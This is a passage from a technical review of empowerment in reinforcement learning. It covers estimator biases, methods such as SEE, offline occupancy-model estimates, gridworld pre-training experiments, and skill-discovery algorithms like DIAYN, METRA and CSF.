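In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) learned the channel from experience, without needing the equations of motion. Their method uses neural networks to compress states and action sequences so that the relationship between them is approximately linear, then applies the water-filling formula. They argued that variational bounds are often biased and unstable and need a lot of data. In their comparison, every method learned to bring a ball to the middle of a box, but only theirs consistently balanced a pendulum. It also worked from images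 of 64 by 64 pixels and kept the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, upright with a horizon of 64 steps.

Zhao and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, but this is true only to the extent that the learned channel matches the world. The linear approximation suits balancing a pendulum, because the pendulum's response to a push changes smoothly from one state to the next. Discovering a new object to push is a sudden change, and Salge and colleagues warn that a linear model blurs it.

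In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) measure control around the agent's planned actions. The standard version of the approximation measures it around a path on which the agent does nothing, which they point out has little to do with what the agent is about to do. On the Hopper, empowerment fluctuated wildly and then fell under the standard version, whereas under theirs the robot got up after a fall and held a crouch. They had not expected crouching to offer more control than standing. Zhao and colleagues' Hopper had stood up straight, so different versions of the approximation may favour different postures, although the two simulations also differed in other ways.

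### Why the estimates mislead

The estimate is too low by different amounts in different states, so the agent can misjudge which states are better. An equal error everywhere would do no harm, because it would leave the ranking unchanged. In the example above, a poor decoder reported 0.63 bits for a state that offered a full bit. The agent would have preferred a state worth 0.7 bits where the decoder worked perfectly. It ends up in states where its actions are easy to identify, which may not be the ones where it has the most control.

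Even a perfect decoder measures only effective empowerment. Garg and colleagues criticise earlier estimators for this because effective empowerment can be a very weak lower bound on potential empowerment. For example, an ant that has not yet learned to kick gains no measurable empowerment by standing next to a ball.

Estimates can also be too high. The lower bound holds on average over fresh data, but a network that has memorised its training data can identify actions from accidental details, so the estimate includes control the agent does not have. Binning has the same problem when there are many bins and few samples, because each action then appears to have its own outcome and every state gets the maximum score.

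Maximising empowerment is also hard because the searches are nested. The agent searches for the best states, but it can only value a state accurately by searching for the best actions or skills from there, and it needs a well-trained decoder to judge those. Finishing the inner searches at every state before each step of the outer one would take far too long, so all the networks learn at once. Each network changes the data the others learn from, which makes training unstable. When Zhao and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds, the variational estimates varied more between runs than those from their own method.

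Finally, an agent cannot measure its control before it knows what its actions do. It has to get that knowledge from a model or from a lot of experience. While the knowledge is incomplete, the agent's uncertainty looks like noise. An unexplored room then looks like one where the agent's actions don't work, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to avoid it. Salge and colleagues considered it an open question how an agent could tell the two apart. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) notes that empowerment is hard to estimate even when the dynamics are known, because mutual information between high-dimensional variables is hard to estimate.

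### Exploiting the estimator

Errors in the estimate matter more once a policy starts to maximise it. If 1,000 states all have a true empowerment of 3 bits, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the highest estimate will typically be about 4.6 bits. An agent maximising the estimate will go to that state, although it is no better than the rest. Maximisation therefore favours states whose empowerment is overestimated, just as an agent with a faulty reward tends to find the faults.

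With learned decoders, errors in the empowerment estimate need not be random, because the decoder and the skills are both trained to raise that estimate and can do so together. For example, the simulated ant could score highly for tiny movements because each skill only had to hold a joint at a slightly different angle, and the decoder only had to learn which angle went with which skill. The estimate may even be correct, since the angles do carry information about the skill.

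In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues add random noise to the states that the decoder sees, so that it cannot rely on differences smaller than the noise. They also restrict the decoder's mathematical form, so that it can only separate skills that move the agent in different directions through a learned map of the states. With a more flexible decoder, the ant's estimated empowerment went up but its behaviour got worse. When they measured empowerment over only the ball's position, the ball reached 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training with the flexible decoder, compared with 539 with the restricted one.

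Useful behaviour is not proof that an estimator is accurate. In Crafter, the agents completed the most achievements, more than nine per game, when the skills' reward lacked a correction term that it needs to remain a lower bound. Without the term, the quantity is no longer an estimate of empowerment.

### Estimation by late 2026

On October 9, 2026, Ji and colleagues wrote in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that they knew of no work that maximised potential empowerment at scale in continuous worlds with many dimensions. *Scaling Empowered Agents*, which shares four authors with that paper, presented such a method the same month. That month, Garg and colleagues also published an estimator that learns from recordings alone.

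The method in *Scaling Empowered Agents* is called SEE, for "Skills Estimate Empowerment". It trains two policies, one that looks for empowered states and one that carries out skills:

1. The first policy runs for 100 steps and stops wherever it has got to.
2. The second policy picks a skill at random and runs it from there, for 300 steps in the continuous worlds and up to 900 in Crafter.
3. A decoder learns to tell from the starting state and a later state which skill was running.
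4. The second policy gets a reward when the decoder can identify its skill.
5. The average value of eight random skills at a state serves as the estimate of empowerment there, and the first policy trains on that estimate.

The handover in the second step matters because it makes the agent practise its skills in the places it has reached. When Ji and colleagues trained the skills only from the usual starting position, the first policy no longer found the middle of the ant's arena.

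Ji and colleagues compared SEE with the methods of Mohamed and Rezende and of Zhao and colleagues on a robot gripper with three blocks and on both versions of the ant experiment, in which empowerment covers either all 42 variables or only the ball's position. SEE brought the gripper to the blocks. It was also the only method that reliably took the ant to the middle of the arena when all the variables counted and to the ball when only the ball counted. With the older methods, the ant barely moved in the first version. In the second, Zhao and colleagues' method sometimes got the ant to the ball, but the ant then kicked the ball into a corner, where the ant should have less control. One weakness of the comparison is that Ji and colleagues had to write their own versions of the older methods, because neither had complete public code. On the pendulum and the ball in a box, those versions did behave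 as Zhao and colleagues had reported.

Nobody can compute exact empowerment in worlds of this size, so it is unclear how many bits off the estimates are. Ji and colleagues judge success by other measures, such as the distance to the ball. They also prove that each round of training can only raise the mutual information, but the proof assumes a perfect decoder, and they acknowledge that neural networks are not perfect decoders.

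SEE also needs a lot of experience. Training took 500 million steps for each ant and 2 billion in Crafter. The Crafter version also copies the game's state and runs new skills from the copy, which is easy in a simulator but impossible for a physical robot.

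## Does empowerment pre-training make later tasks easier to learn?

Two studies have tested whether empowerment helps an agent with later tasks. Schneider and colleagues ran the more direct test, in a gridworld small enough to calculate empowerment exactly. Pre-training made later learning faster for simple algorithms but had no clear effect on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a stronger and widely used algorithm. Garg and colleagues worked mostly with simulated robots, where they had to estimate empowerment from recordings, and used the estimate to guide exploration. This helped on five of their nine combinations of task and recordings and made little difference on the other four.

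### The flattening problem

Pre-training an agent on empowerment requires choosing a horizon, and a bad choice can leave the agent with nothing to learn. Suppose an agent in an empty five-by-five grid can move up, down, left or right, or wait. With a horizon of two steps, it can reach 13 cells from the centre and 6 from a corner. The centre therefore has 3.70 bits of empowerment and the corner 2.58, which gives the agent a reason to leave the corner.

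Opposite corners are eight steps apart, so the agent can get from any cell to any other in eight steps. Every cell therefore has the same empowerment, $\log_2 25 = 4.64$ bits. Since this makes the reward the same everywhere, no policy is better than any other.

| Horizon | Cells reachable from the centre | Cells reachable from a corner | Difference in empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 | 3 | 0.74 bits |
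| 2 steps | 13 | 6 | 1.12 bits |
| 4 steps | 25 | 15 | 0.74 bits |
| 6 steps | 25 | 22 | 0.18 bits |
| 8 steps | 25 | 25 | 0 bits |

A very short horizon causes problems too. With a one-step horizon, the nine cells that don't touch a wall all have 2.32 bits of empowerment, so an agent that has moved one cell in from the edge has no reason to go further. The best horizon depends on the size and layout of the world, which the designer may not know in advance.

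Schneider and colleagues' discounted empowerment avoids the choice by adding up the values for many horizons:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k \, \mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{k+1}$ is the empowerment for a horizon of $k+1$ steps, and $\lambda$ is a discount factor, separate from the $\gamma$ that discounts later rewards. They set $\lambda$ to 0.95 and $H$ to 32, the length of an episode. One-step empowerment then has a weight of 1, two-step empowerment 0.95, and 32-step empowerment about 0.2.

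On the five-by-five grid, this formula gives 72.3 for the centre and 68.4 for a corner. Horizons of eight steps or more add the same amount to both, so the whole difference comes from the first seven. The longer horizons do no harm here, and in a larger world they would help to distinguish places that score similarly over a few steps.

### The gridworld experiment

Schneider and colleagues first trained agents with discounted empowerment as the reward, then fine-tuned them to reach a goal cell. For comparison, they trained other agents on the same goals from random starting weights. They repeated this with five algorithms:

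- REINFORCE, the simplest, lets the agent finish an episode and then makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the reward that followed.
- REINFORCE with a baseline subtracts the reward that the agent would normally expect, so that only better-than-usual results reinforce an action.
- Actor-critic trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and uses the predictions to judge each step without waiting for the episode to end.
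- PPO is a more refined actor-critic method that limits how far the policy can change in one update.
- The deep Q-network (DQN) has no separate policy. It predicts the future reward of every action and mostly takes the one with the highest prediction.

With the first three algorithms, the agent's only input was its own position, and each fine-tuning run had a single fixed goal. Schneider and colleagues fine-tuned on all 167 possible goals with five random seeds each, for a total of 835 runs per algorithm. With PPO and DQN, the input was an image of the grid that included the goal, and the goal moved to a random cell in each episode.

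| Algorithm | Input | Goal | Effect of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | own position | fixed | clearly faster learning |
| REINFORCE with baseline | own position | fixed | clearly faster, by as much or more |
| Actor-critic | own position | fixed | faster, by a smaller margin |
| PPO | image | random | no clear difference |
| DQN | image | random | disputed within the paper |

According to the paper's text, DQN learned faster and reached better final performance, but according to a figure caption, the differences for both PPO and DQN were comparatively minor. Both can be true if the gain was real but small. The paper presents its results as learning curves and does not give the number of steps saved.

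Those curves leave out the pre-training steps. The REINFORCE and actor-critic agents pre-trained for 16 million steps and then had another 16 million for fine-tuning. An agent that needs to reach just one goal would probably do better if it trained on that goal from the start. Spread over 167 goals, pre-training takes about 96,000 steps per goal, which faster learning can make up for much more easily.

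The REINFORCE agents also showed the flattening problem in practice. Pre-training helped more as the horizon grew beyond one step, but helped less once the horizon was too long. Discounted empowerment did well without a tuned horizon, and changing $\lambda$ made little difference.

In a noisy version of the grid, the environment pushed the agent to one side of its intended direction 20% of the time. Schneider and colleagues calculated five-step empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and pre-training again made REINFORCE learn faster. They did not report results for the other algorithms in this version.

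They also compared two kinds of policy that could be called empowerment-maximising. Both gave REINFORCE a better start than random weights, but the empowerment-seeking policy did better than the capacity-achieving one, although a theorem about skill learning had favoured the latter. This may be because the capacity-achieving policy is close to random. In an open cell, its one-step version chooses all five actions equally often, roughly as an untrained network does, so it can differ from that network only near walls. An empowerment-seeking policy has a direction to move in from almost every cell.

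### Variance reduction as an explanation

Schneider and colleagues suspect that pre-training helps by reducing variance, meaning the random variation between policy updates. REINFORCE has high variance because the credit a move gets depends partly on what happens later in the episode, so a good early move gets no credit if the agent then wanders off. Actor-critic methods, PPO and DQN all have their own ways of reducing variance, so pre-training would help them less. The results fit this explanation, with large gains for REINFORCE, smaller gains for actor-critic and no clear gains for PPO.

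I would expect the opposite of one result if this were the whole story, however.

If pre-training helped by reducing variance, adding a baseline to REINFORCE should have shrunk the gain, because a baseline also reduces variance. The gain was instead as large or larger. The paper also includes no measurement of the variance.

Another weakness of the comparison between algorithms is that only the PPO and DQN agents had to read the goal's position from an image. Pre-training gave them no practice at this, because the most empowered cell is in the same place in every episode. Their poor results may come from the task rather than the algorithm.

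PPO can benefit from other kinds of pre-training. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) pre-trained PPO agents on data from an expert policy in 15 simulated robotics environments, and on average they then needed less experience. Pre-training the critic as well as the policy raised sample efficiency by a further 30.9%. But keeping the critic's pre-trained weights, rather than starting again from random ones, made no difference for Schneider and colleagues' PPO agents. Their critic had learned to predict empowerment, which is little help in predicting how soon the agent will reach a goal.

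The gains for REINFORCE could also arise simply because a pre-trained agent explores from a better place. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and in an open grid a random walk of 32 steps typically ends about five cells from where it began. A pre-trained agent goes straight to a well-connected area, near more of the possible goals. Schneider and colleagues' results fit both explanations.

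### Limits of the gridworld test

Every task in the experiment was to reach a cell, and the results average over all the cells. As in the earlier corridor example, this suits empowerment well because the goals are spread out. The average can also hide goals that pre-training made harder to learn, such as one at the end of a long corridor. No task required the agent to use up its options or to do anything other than move.

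Schneider and colleagues could also calculate empowerment exactly because they knew the rules of the grid, so their agents never had to cope with a bad estimate and never learned to exploit one. The researchers expect larger benefits in complex worlds, where exploration is harder and variance is higher, but leave estimating empowerment there to future work.

The most important omission is a comparison with other ways of pre-training. The control agents had no pre-training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether empowerment is better than, say, a reward for visiting new cells. Any training that teaches an agent to cross the grid purposefully might give some of the same benefit.

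### Learning empowerment from recordings

Garg and colleagues start from the fact that robotics and other fields now have large collections of recorded behaviour without rewards. Most empowerment estimators cannot use these recordings because they need the agent to run a known skill, then test whether that skill can be identified from the outcome. In a recording, nobody knows which skill the policy was running.

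Their solution is to learn what would happen under skills that nobody has ever run. For each skill $z$, an occupancy model predicts where the agent will be at a random future moment if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the skill from then on. The prediction has to satisfy

$$Q^z(s_+ \mid s, a) = (1 - \gamma)\,[s_+ = s] + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^z(s_+ \mid s')$$

Here $Q^z$ is the prediction after the agent chooses $a$, $V^z$ is the prediction before it chooses, and the square bracket equals 1 if $s_+$ is the current state and 0 otherwise. The first term covers the possibility that the random moment is now, which has a probability of 1% when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The second term covers the possibility that the moment comes later, after the agent has moved to $s'$, and uses the model's own prediction from $s'$.

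This equation needs only a single recorded step, from $s$ through $a$ to $s'$, taken by any policy. By applying it to many steps, the model can piece together the path of a skill that was never recorded in full, as long as the recordings contain similar steps.

The model represents situations and future states as points in a 256-dimensional space. The closer a future state's point is to the situation's point, the more likely that state is. Each prediction is therefore a bell curve in that space, which the algorithm can easily sample from.

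The policy update uses these predictions to make the skills more distinct. Suppose two skills both turn left at a junction. If the occupancy model predicts that turning right would take one of them to places no other skill visits, the update makes that skill more likely to turn right. For this comparison, the algorithm changes one skill's action in one state and assumes that all the skills otherwise stay the same.

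A penalty keeps the skills close to the recorded actions, since the model is unreliable for actions it has never seen. The full objective for the policy is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{E}_\Delta(s; \pi, z) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert a - \mu(s,z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $\mathcal{E}_\Delta$ is the empowerment after the change, $a$ is the recorded action, $\mu(s,z)$ is the skill's average action and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

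Once training ends, the estimator compares each skill's predicted future with the average over all $K$ skills:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{z=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{s_+ \sim V^z(\cdot \mid s)} \left[\log \frac{V^z(s_+ \mid s)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{z'} V^{z'}(s_+ \mid s)}\right]$$

Here $V^z(s_+ \mid s)$ is the learned occupancy model for skill $z$. If all the skills lead to the same places, the fraction is 1 and the estimate is zero. Garg and colleagues used 50 skills, so if every skill led somewhere different, the fraction would be 50 and the estimate would be about 5.6 bits, the maximum for 50 skills.

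### What the maps show

Nobody can calculate the true empowerment in these environments, so Garg and colleagues mapped the estimates and checked whether they looked sensible. In a maze, the estimate for a simulated ant peaked at the two corridor junctions and fell in dead ends and corners. In the arena with a ball, it peaked next to the ball. As described earlier, it collapsed at the random teleporters.

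The estimates also changed plausibly over time. As the ant walked up to the ball, its estimated empowerment rose. It dropped sharply when the ant kicked the ball away and recovered as the ant caught up. For a robot arm, the estimate rose as the gripper took hold of a cube but fell while it carried the cube through the air. Garg and colleagues attribute the drop to the gripper having fewer choices, since it must stay closed to keep control of the cube. The estimate rose again when the arm put the cube down and could either pick it back up or move away.

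Garg and colleagues found that the strength of the penalty has to lie within a range of about one order of magnitude. In one set of recordings, the ant did little near the ball except dribble it. Making the penalty ten times stronger caused all the skills to copy the dribbling, so they became impossible to tell apart. The map then had a hole where the ball was, although the ant's real options there had not changed. By contrast, varying the noise in the skills' actions a thousandfold barely affected the average estimate in the maze.

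For comparison, they adapted four existing estimators to work with recordings, and none produced a comparable map:

- A contrastive method, which learns to distinguish the true future of an action from the futures of other actions, found the broad trends but was noisy.
- A variant that compared each recorded action with imitations of the recorded behaviour also failed.
- Another variant used a different bound on mutual information, and its estimates grew almost without limit.
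- An estimator based on a skill-learning method called DADS reported close to its maximum value almost everywhere.

The first three measure how much the recorded actions reveal about the future, which depends on how the agent happened to behave. An agent that always turned left at a junction would appear to have no control there. The DADS version does look for skills, but it assigns each recorded step to a skill after seeing where the step led. That probably explains its high scores, because labels based on outcomes will match the outcomes even if the agent had no influence over them. Live interaction could correct such mistakes by providing new experience, which a fixed set of recordings can't do.

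### Agents that stay where they have control

Garg and colleagues decided against adding these estimates to the task reward, because an agent would receive the empowerment reward at every step and might do best to stay where it is. Suppose a junction has 3 bits of empowerment and a goal worth 10 points lies at the end of a 20-step corridor, where every cell has 1 bit. On a trip to the goal and back, the agent receives 2 fewer points on each of 40 steps than it would at the junction, or about 66 fewer in total with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. The goal is worth only about 8 points after the same discounting, so the agent stays at the junction.

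*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that an agent that maximises empowerment could stay in a small area as long as it can reach many states from there. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues saw this in a robot gripper they trained, which moved behind some blocks and stayed there until the policy that runs skills took over.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that an agent may also pass up information to keep its control. In their example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once at an unknown time or never. When the machine starts, the agent can find out whether the alarm will ever ring, but doing so permanently turns off a display whose digits the agent could otherwise change with a button. The display adds one bit of empowerment every other step, while knowing about the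 alarm adds none. They prove that under every policy with the highest long-run average empowerment, the agent keeps the display and never finds out about the alarm. Such an agent would be badly prepared for a later task that depended on the alarm.

Garg and colleagues' bonus for passing through an empowered state avoids the problem. They train a network $B$ to predict the highest estimate anywhere along the path:

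$$\min_B \; \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(B(s_t, a_t) - \max_{0 \leq k \leq T} \hat{\mathcal{E}}(s_k)\Big)^2\right]$$

In the junction example, if an episode passes through the junction and ends in the corridor, the highest value along the way is 3 bits. Every action in the episode has that target, including the ones that led away from the junction. An episode spent entirely at the junction has the same target, so the agent gains by reaching the junction and isn't penalised for leaving it.

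To choose an action, the agent adds this bonus, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, to a score for how likely the action is to lead to the goal. The weight shrinks to zero over the first half of training, so in the second half the agent uses only the goal score.

### Results on exploration tasks

Garg and colleagues tested the bonus on four tasks in which the agent gets no signal until it reaches its goal. Each task had two or three sets of recordings of different quality, making nine combinations in total, and they ran each combination with five random seeds. The baseline agent trained on the same recordings without the bonus. It used contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns to recognise whether a goal is reached at some point after an action.

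| Task | Possible goals | Recordings with which the bonus helped | Recordings with which it made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant walks through a maze | 25 | long purposeful runs; short segments | near-random movement |
| Point moves through a maze with teleporters | 41 | short segments | long purposeful runs |
| Ant pushes a ball to a goal | 8 | none | long purposeful runs; short segments |
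| Arm moves a cube | 30 | long purposeful runs; noisy actions | none |

The ball task is the surprising one, because its map had such a clear peak at the ball. But the ant starts only about three units from the ball, so it may never have had much trouble finding it. The ant also has to learn which way to push, even if it already knows that the ball is a good place to be.

Combining the bonus with random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, gave better results than that method alone on the cube and in both mazes. Adding the bonus to SUPE, a method that explores using skills learned from recordings, sped up learning on the cube and in the ant's maze.

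These comparisons are somewhat biased towards the bonus, because Garg and colleagues tried three weights for each combination and reported the best one, while the basic agent had no bonus to tune. The weight matters on the cube task, where 10 worked best and 3 improved only slightly on having no bonus. In the ant's maze, all three weights helped, so luck is a less likely explanation there.

Garg and colleagues also test a different claim from Schneider and colleagues'. They pre-train an exploration bonus and keep it, but the agent that learns the task starts with an untrained policy. Their results are evidence that places where an agent has a lot of control are worth exploring around. The gridworld experiment remains the most direct evidence on whether a policy that seeks control is a good starting point for fine-tuning.

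### Larger and later tests

No published study appears to have repeated the gridworld experiment in a larger world. Ji and colleagues' agents come closest in scale. A natural next step would be to give their Crafter agents a task, such as making a particular tool, and compare how many steps they and untrained agents need.

Chung and colleagues combined empowerment with a task, but in planning rather than pre-training. Their controller simulates possible actions a short way ahead and picks the best. The task was to swing up a pendulum, either on its own or mounted on a cart, with a reward only when it was nearly upright. With the task reward alone, the controller failed every time because none of its simulated plans got close enough to earn a reward. With empowerment alone, it had a moderately high success rate, and with both it did better. The task favours empowerment because the upright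 position is both the goal and where the controller has the most control.

Other researchers have tested the same kind of pre-training with a different objective. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, train a single policy to spread its time evenly over all the states it can reach. In a world with a finite number of states, their method, ROVER, minimises

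$$\sum_s d^\pi(s)^2$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of time that the policy spends in state $s$. On the five-by-five grid, a policy that visits all cells equally scores 0.04, the best possible value. An empowerment-seeking policy that walks to the centre and stays there scores close to 1, the worst.

Pratticò and colleagues tested ROVER in gridworld mazes and rooms joined by narrow corridors. Several other methods visited most of the world during pre-training but ended with a policy that stayed in one region. ROVER's final policy could cover the whole world again in about a tenth of the steps the first exploration took. It also gave agents a better start on later goal-reaching tasks than the standard methods in the comparison.

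In tasks like these, where the goal could be in any cell, practice at going everywhere seems at least as useful as practice at reaching the centre. But the five rival methods in their main comparison did not include empowerment-seeking, and Schneider and colleagues tested no rival methods, so we still don't know which kind of practice gives an agent the better start.

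## How does it relate to unsupervised skill discovery?

Unsupervised skill discovery teaches an agent many different behaviours before it has a task. Most methods for it maximise effective empowerment, the influence that a particular set of skills has over the future from a given state. They don't reward the agent for moving to a state where a larger set of skills would be possible. Ji and colleagues note in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that these methods generally assume the agent always starts in the same state, so the skills it learns are specific to that state.

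In the earlier corridor of nine cells, with a horizon of four steps, an agent that starts at the left end can reach five cells. Through skill discovery it can learn five distinguishable skills, one for each cell, or 2.32 bits. An empowerment-seeking policy would move the agent to the middle, where nine such skills are possible, but the agent wouldn't learn to carry out any of them.

An agent can do both. The SEE method described earlier has a separate policy for each, whereas *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) deals only with the search for large skill sets.

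### One round of training

Most skill-discovery methods are variations on the same loop. This version comes from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, whose method, DIAYN, is probably the best known:

1. The algorithm picks a code $z$ at random, for example one of four.
2. The agent acts for a whole episode with the policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, keeping the same code throughout.
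3. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state the agent visits and gives a probability for every code. It does the job of the decoder described earlier, but it guesses skills instead of actions.
4. The agent receives a reward for each state, which is higher the more probability the discriminator gave to the correct code.
5. The algorithm updates the policy to earn more reward and the discriminator to guess better.

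The reward in the fourth step is

$$r = \log_2 q(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct code and $p(z)$ is the probability of picking that code in the first place. With four equally likely skills, a discriminator that is 90% sure of the right one produces a reward of $\log_2(0.9/0.25) = 1.85$ bits, out of a possible 2. If it has no idea and gives every code 25%, the reward is zero. If it gives the right code only 5%, the reward is −2.32 bits.

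The average reward is the variational lower bound on effective empowerment. Suppose the discriminator assigns 90% probability to one code each time, splits the rest evenly among the others, and that code is correct 90% of the time. The occasional wrong guesses are heavily penalised and lower the average reward to 1.37 bits.

At first, all the skills look alike. If the agent drifts left slightly more often under code 2 by chance, the discriminator learns to associate leftward movement with that code, and the agent then gets more reward for going further left under it. Because the policy and the discriminator both benefit when the skills become easier to tell apart, Eysenbach and colleagues expected training to be more stable than in methods where two networks compete.

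### What the early methods changed

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra introduced this approach in 2016 with Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC). Their discriminator received only the state in which a skill ended, so the agent got no reward until the last step. VIC also learned how often to use each skill, as the definition of channel capacity suggests. But Eysenbach and colleagues found that this led VIC to pick the most distinctive skills more often, so those skills got more practice, and it soon used only a handful.

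DIAYN keeps all the skills equally likely and applies its discriminator to every state instead of only the last. It also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible while remaining recognisable. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that in gridworlds the best solution divides the cells evenly among the skills, with each skill spending equal time in all of its cells.

Skills can begin the same way and diverge later. In one experiment, the agent started in a narrow hallway that led to a large room, and it learned skills that all went down the hallway and then spread out in the room. Skill discovery took the agent to a place with more options, but only because the skills were easier to tell apart there.

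Without any task reward, a simulated half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards and do flips, and a hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. An ant learned to jump and to walk along curves, but never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then took the skill that scored best on a standard task for each robot and fine-tuned it. All three robots learned faster than agents with random starting weights, though the learning curves leave out the pre-training steps, as in the gridworld experiment. Keeping the pre-trained critic also helped, because the discriminator's reward was close to the task reward for the best skill. Schneider and colleagues' PPO agents did not benefit from a critic trained on empowerment.

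Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, proposed VALOR, whose decoder receives 11 states sampled from across the whole episode. It can therefore distinguish two skills that visit the same places in a different order. The decoder isn't given the actions, because the agent could otherwise use them to signal its code while ignoring its environment. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of these methods, likens VALOR to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, because the agent encodes the code in its path through the environment and the decoder recovers it from that path.

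Sharma and colleagues' Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills (DADS) measures mutual information by how much knowing the skill reduces uncertainty about the state, the reverse of DIAYN's approach. It trains a network to predict where a skill will take the agent next. A skill scores well if its effects are easy to predict but differ from those of the other skills. The agent can later use the same network to plan, by predicting where a sequence of skills would lead.

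### Skills that barely differ

With all these methods, two skills can be easy to tell apart and still be nearly the same, which is the weakness behind the simulated ant's tiny movements. Suppose four skills move a robot one centimetre north, south, east and west. If its sensors are accurate, these skills score 2 bits. Four skills that move it ten metres in those directions also score 2 bits, so the agent has no reason to go further than a centimetre.

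In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained ten skills in a maze with each of several methods for 250,000 steps. DIAYN and DADS both learned skills with clearly separate paths, but none of the skills reached the far side of the maze.

Eysenbach and colleagues knew about the problem and made DIAYN's actions random to prevent it. Suppose the randomness scatters the end point of each skill with a standard deviation of one metre. If two skills aim for points a centimetre apart, the discriminator can hardly do better than chance, but if the points are four metres apart, it can be right 98% of the time. The randomness pushes the skills apart, but only for the first few metres, because moving from four metres to forty could raise the accuracy by only two more percentage points. VALOR samples states sparsely, which makes quick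 jitters less useful as a signal, but it doesn't reward distance either.

In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) concluded that mutual information was the wrong objective because it doesn't account for distance. They replaced it with the Wasserstein dependency measure, which is how far one would have to move the states and skills to turn their real pairing into a shuffled one, in which the skill has nothing to do with the state. Because it measures distance, it keeps growing as the skills spread out.

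For distance they use the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. This works for camera images too, where two views of a room may differ in most of their pixels and still be one step apart. METRA learns a map $\phi$ that gives each state a position in a space with few dimensions, and each code $z$ is a direction in that space. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi, \phi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)^\top z\right] \quad \text{with } \lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s) \rVert \leq 1 \text{ for states one step apart}$$

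The agent is rewarded for moving across the map in the direction of its code, and the constraint keeps distances on the map from overstating how far the agent has moved. If the code points east, an agent that moves east by one unit of the map per step receives a total reward of 50 after 50 steps, while an agent that takes one such step and stops receives 1. A discriminator might have given both agents the maximum reward.

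Because the map has few dimensions, METRA uses them for the changes that take longest to bring about. For an ant in an open field, these are changes in its position rather than in the angles of its legs. Park and colleagues report that METRA was the first unsupervised method to discover, from images alone, varied ways for a simulated quadruped and humanoid to move.

### Does METRA need a new objective?

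Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that METRA works for a reason that has little to do with Wasserstein distances. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) They noticed that METRA's code applies the constraint only on average, so some steps can be longer than 1 if others are shorter. After 20 million steps of training with an ant, the average squared length was 0.988, but individual steps varied. With the constraint in this form, METRA's way of learning the map is approximately the same as maximising a known lower bound on mutual information:

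$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\phi^\top z\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\, e^{\Delta\phi^\top z'}\Big]$$

Here $\Delta\phi$ is the agent's movement across the map in one step, and $z'$ is a code picked at random. The first term is large when the agent moves in the direction of its own code. The second term penalises movement that would also fit other codes.

METRA uses both terms, approximately, to learn the map, but trains the policy on the first term alone. Dropping the second term, a penalty, raises the reward for long steps much more than for short ones. On a two-dimensional map, a step of length 5 in exactly the right direction gets a reward of 5 without the penalty and 1.7 with it. A step of length 1 gets 1 without the penalty and 0.76 with it.

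Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method on this basis, contrastive successor features (CSF). It uses the bound above to learn the map, and the bound's first term to reward the policy. Its critic predicts the agent's whole future movement across the map, so a prediction can be scored against a code by multiplying the two. On six simulated robot tasks, CSF did about as well as METRA overall, though each did better on some tasks.

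Their experiments with the ant only partly support mutual information. When they replaced METRA's way of learning the map with the bound, performance stayed the same, so the Wasserstein measure does not seem to be essential. But when they put the penalty back into CSF's reward, so that the policy maximised the full bound, the agent failed to discover skills. They interpret the reward without the penalty as mutual information minus a second information term. The experiments therefore support a weaker version of Park and colleagues' original complaint, because maximising mutual information alone did not make the agent explore.

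### Larger sets of skills

In *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) fault the way earlier methods estimate mutual information. They argue that a discriminator trained on the agent's current skills will undervalue any very different set of skills.

Suppose skill 1 goes left and skill 2 goes right, and the discriminator identifies each with 90% probability. If the agent swaps them, the new set is just as varied and still carries 1 bit. But the old discriminator now gives the correct skill a probability of only 10%, so it scores the new set at $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ bits. An agent may therefore never try changing several skills at once, even if that would give a much better set, because the old discriminator would score the change as a loss.

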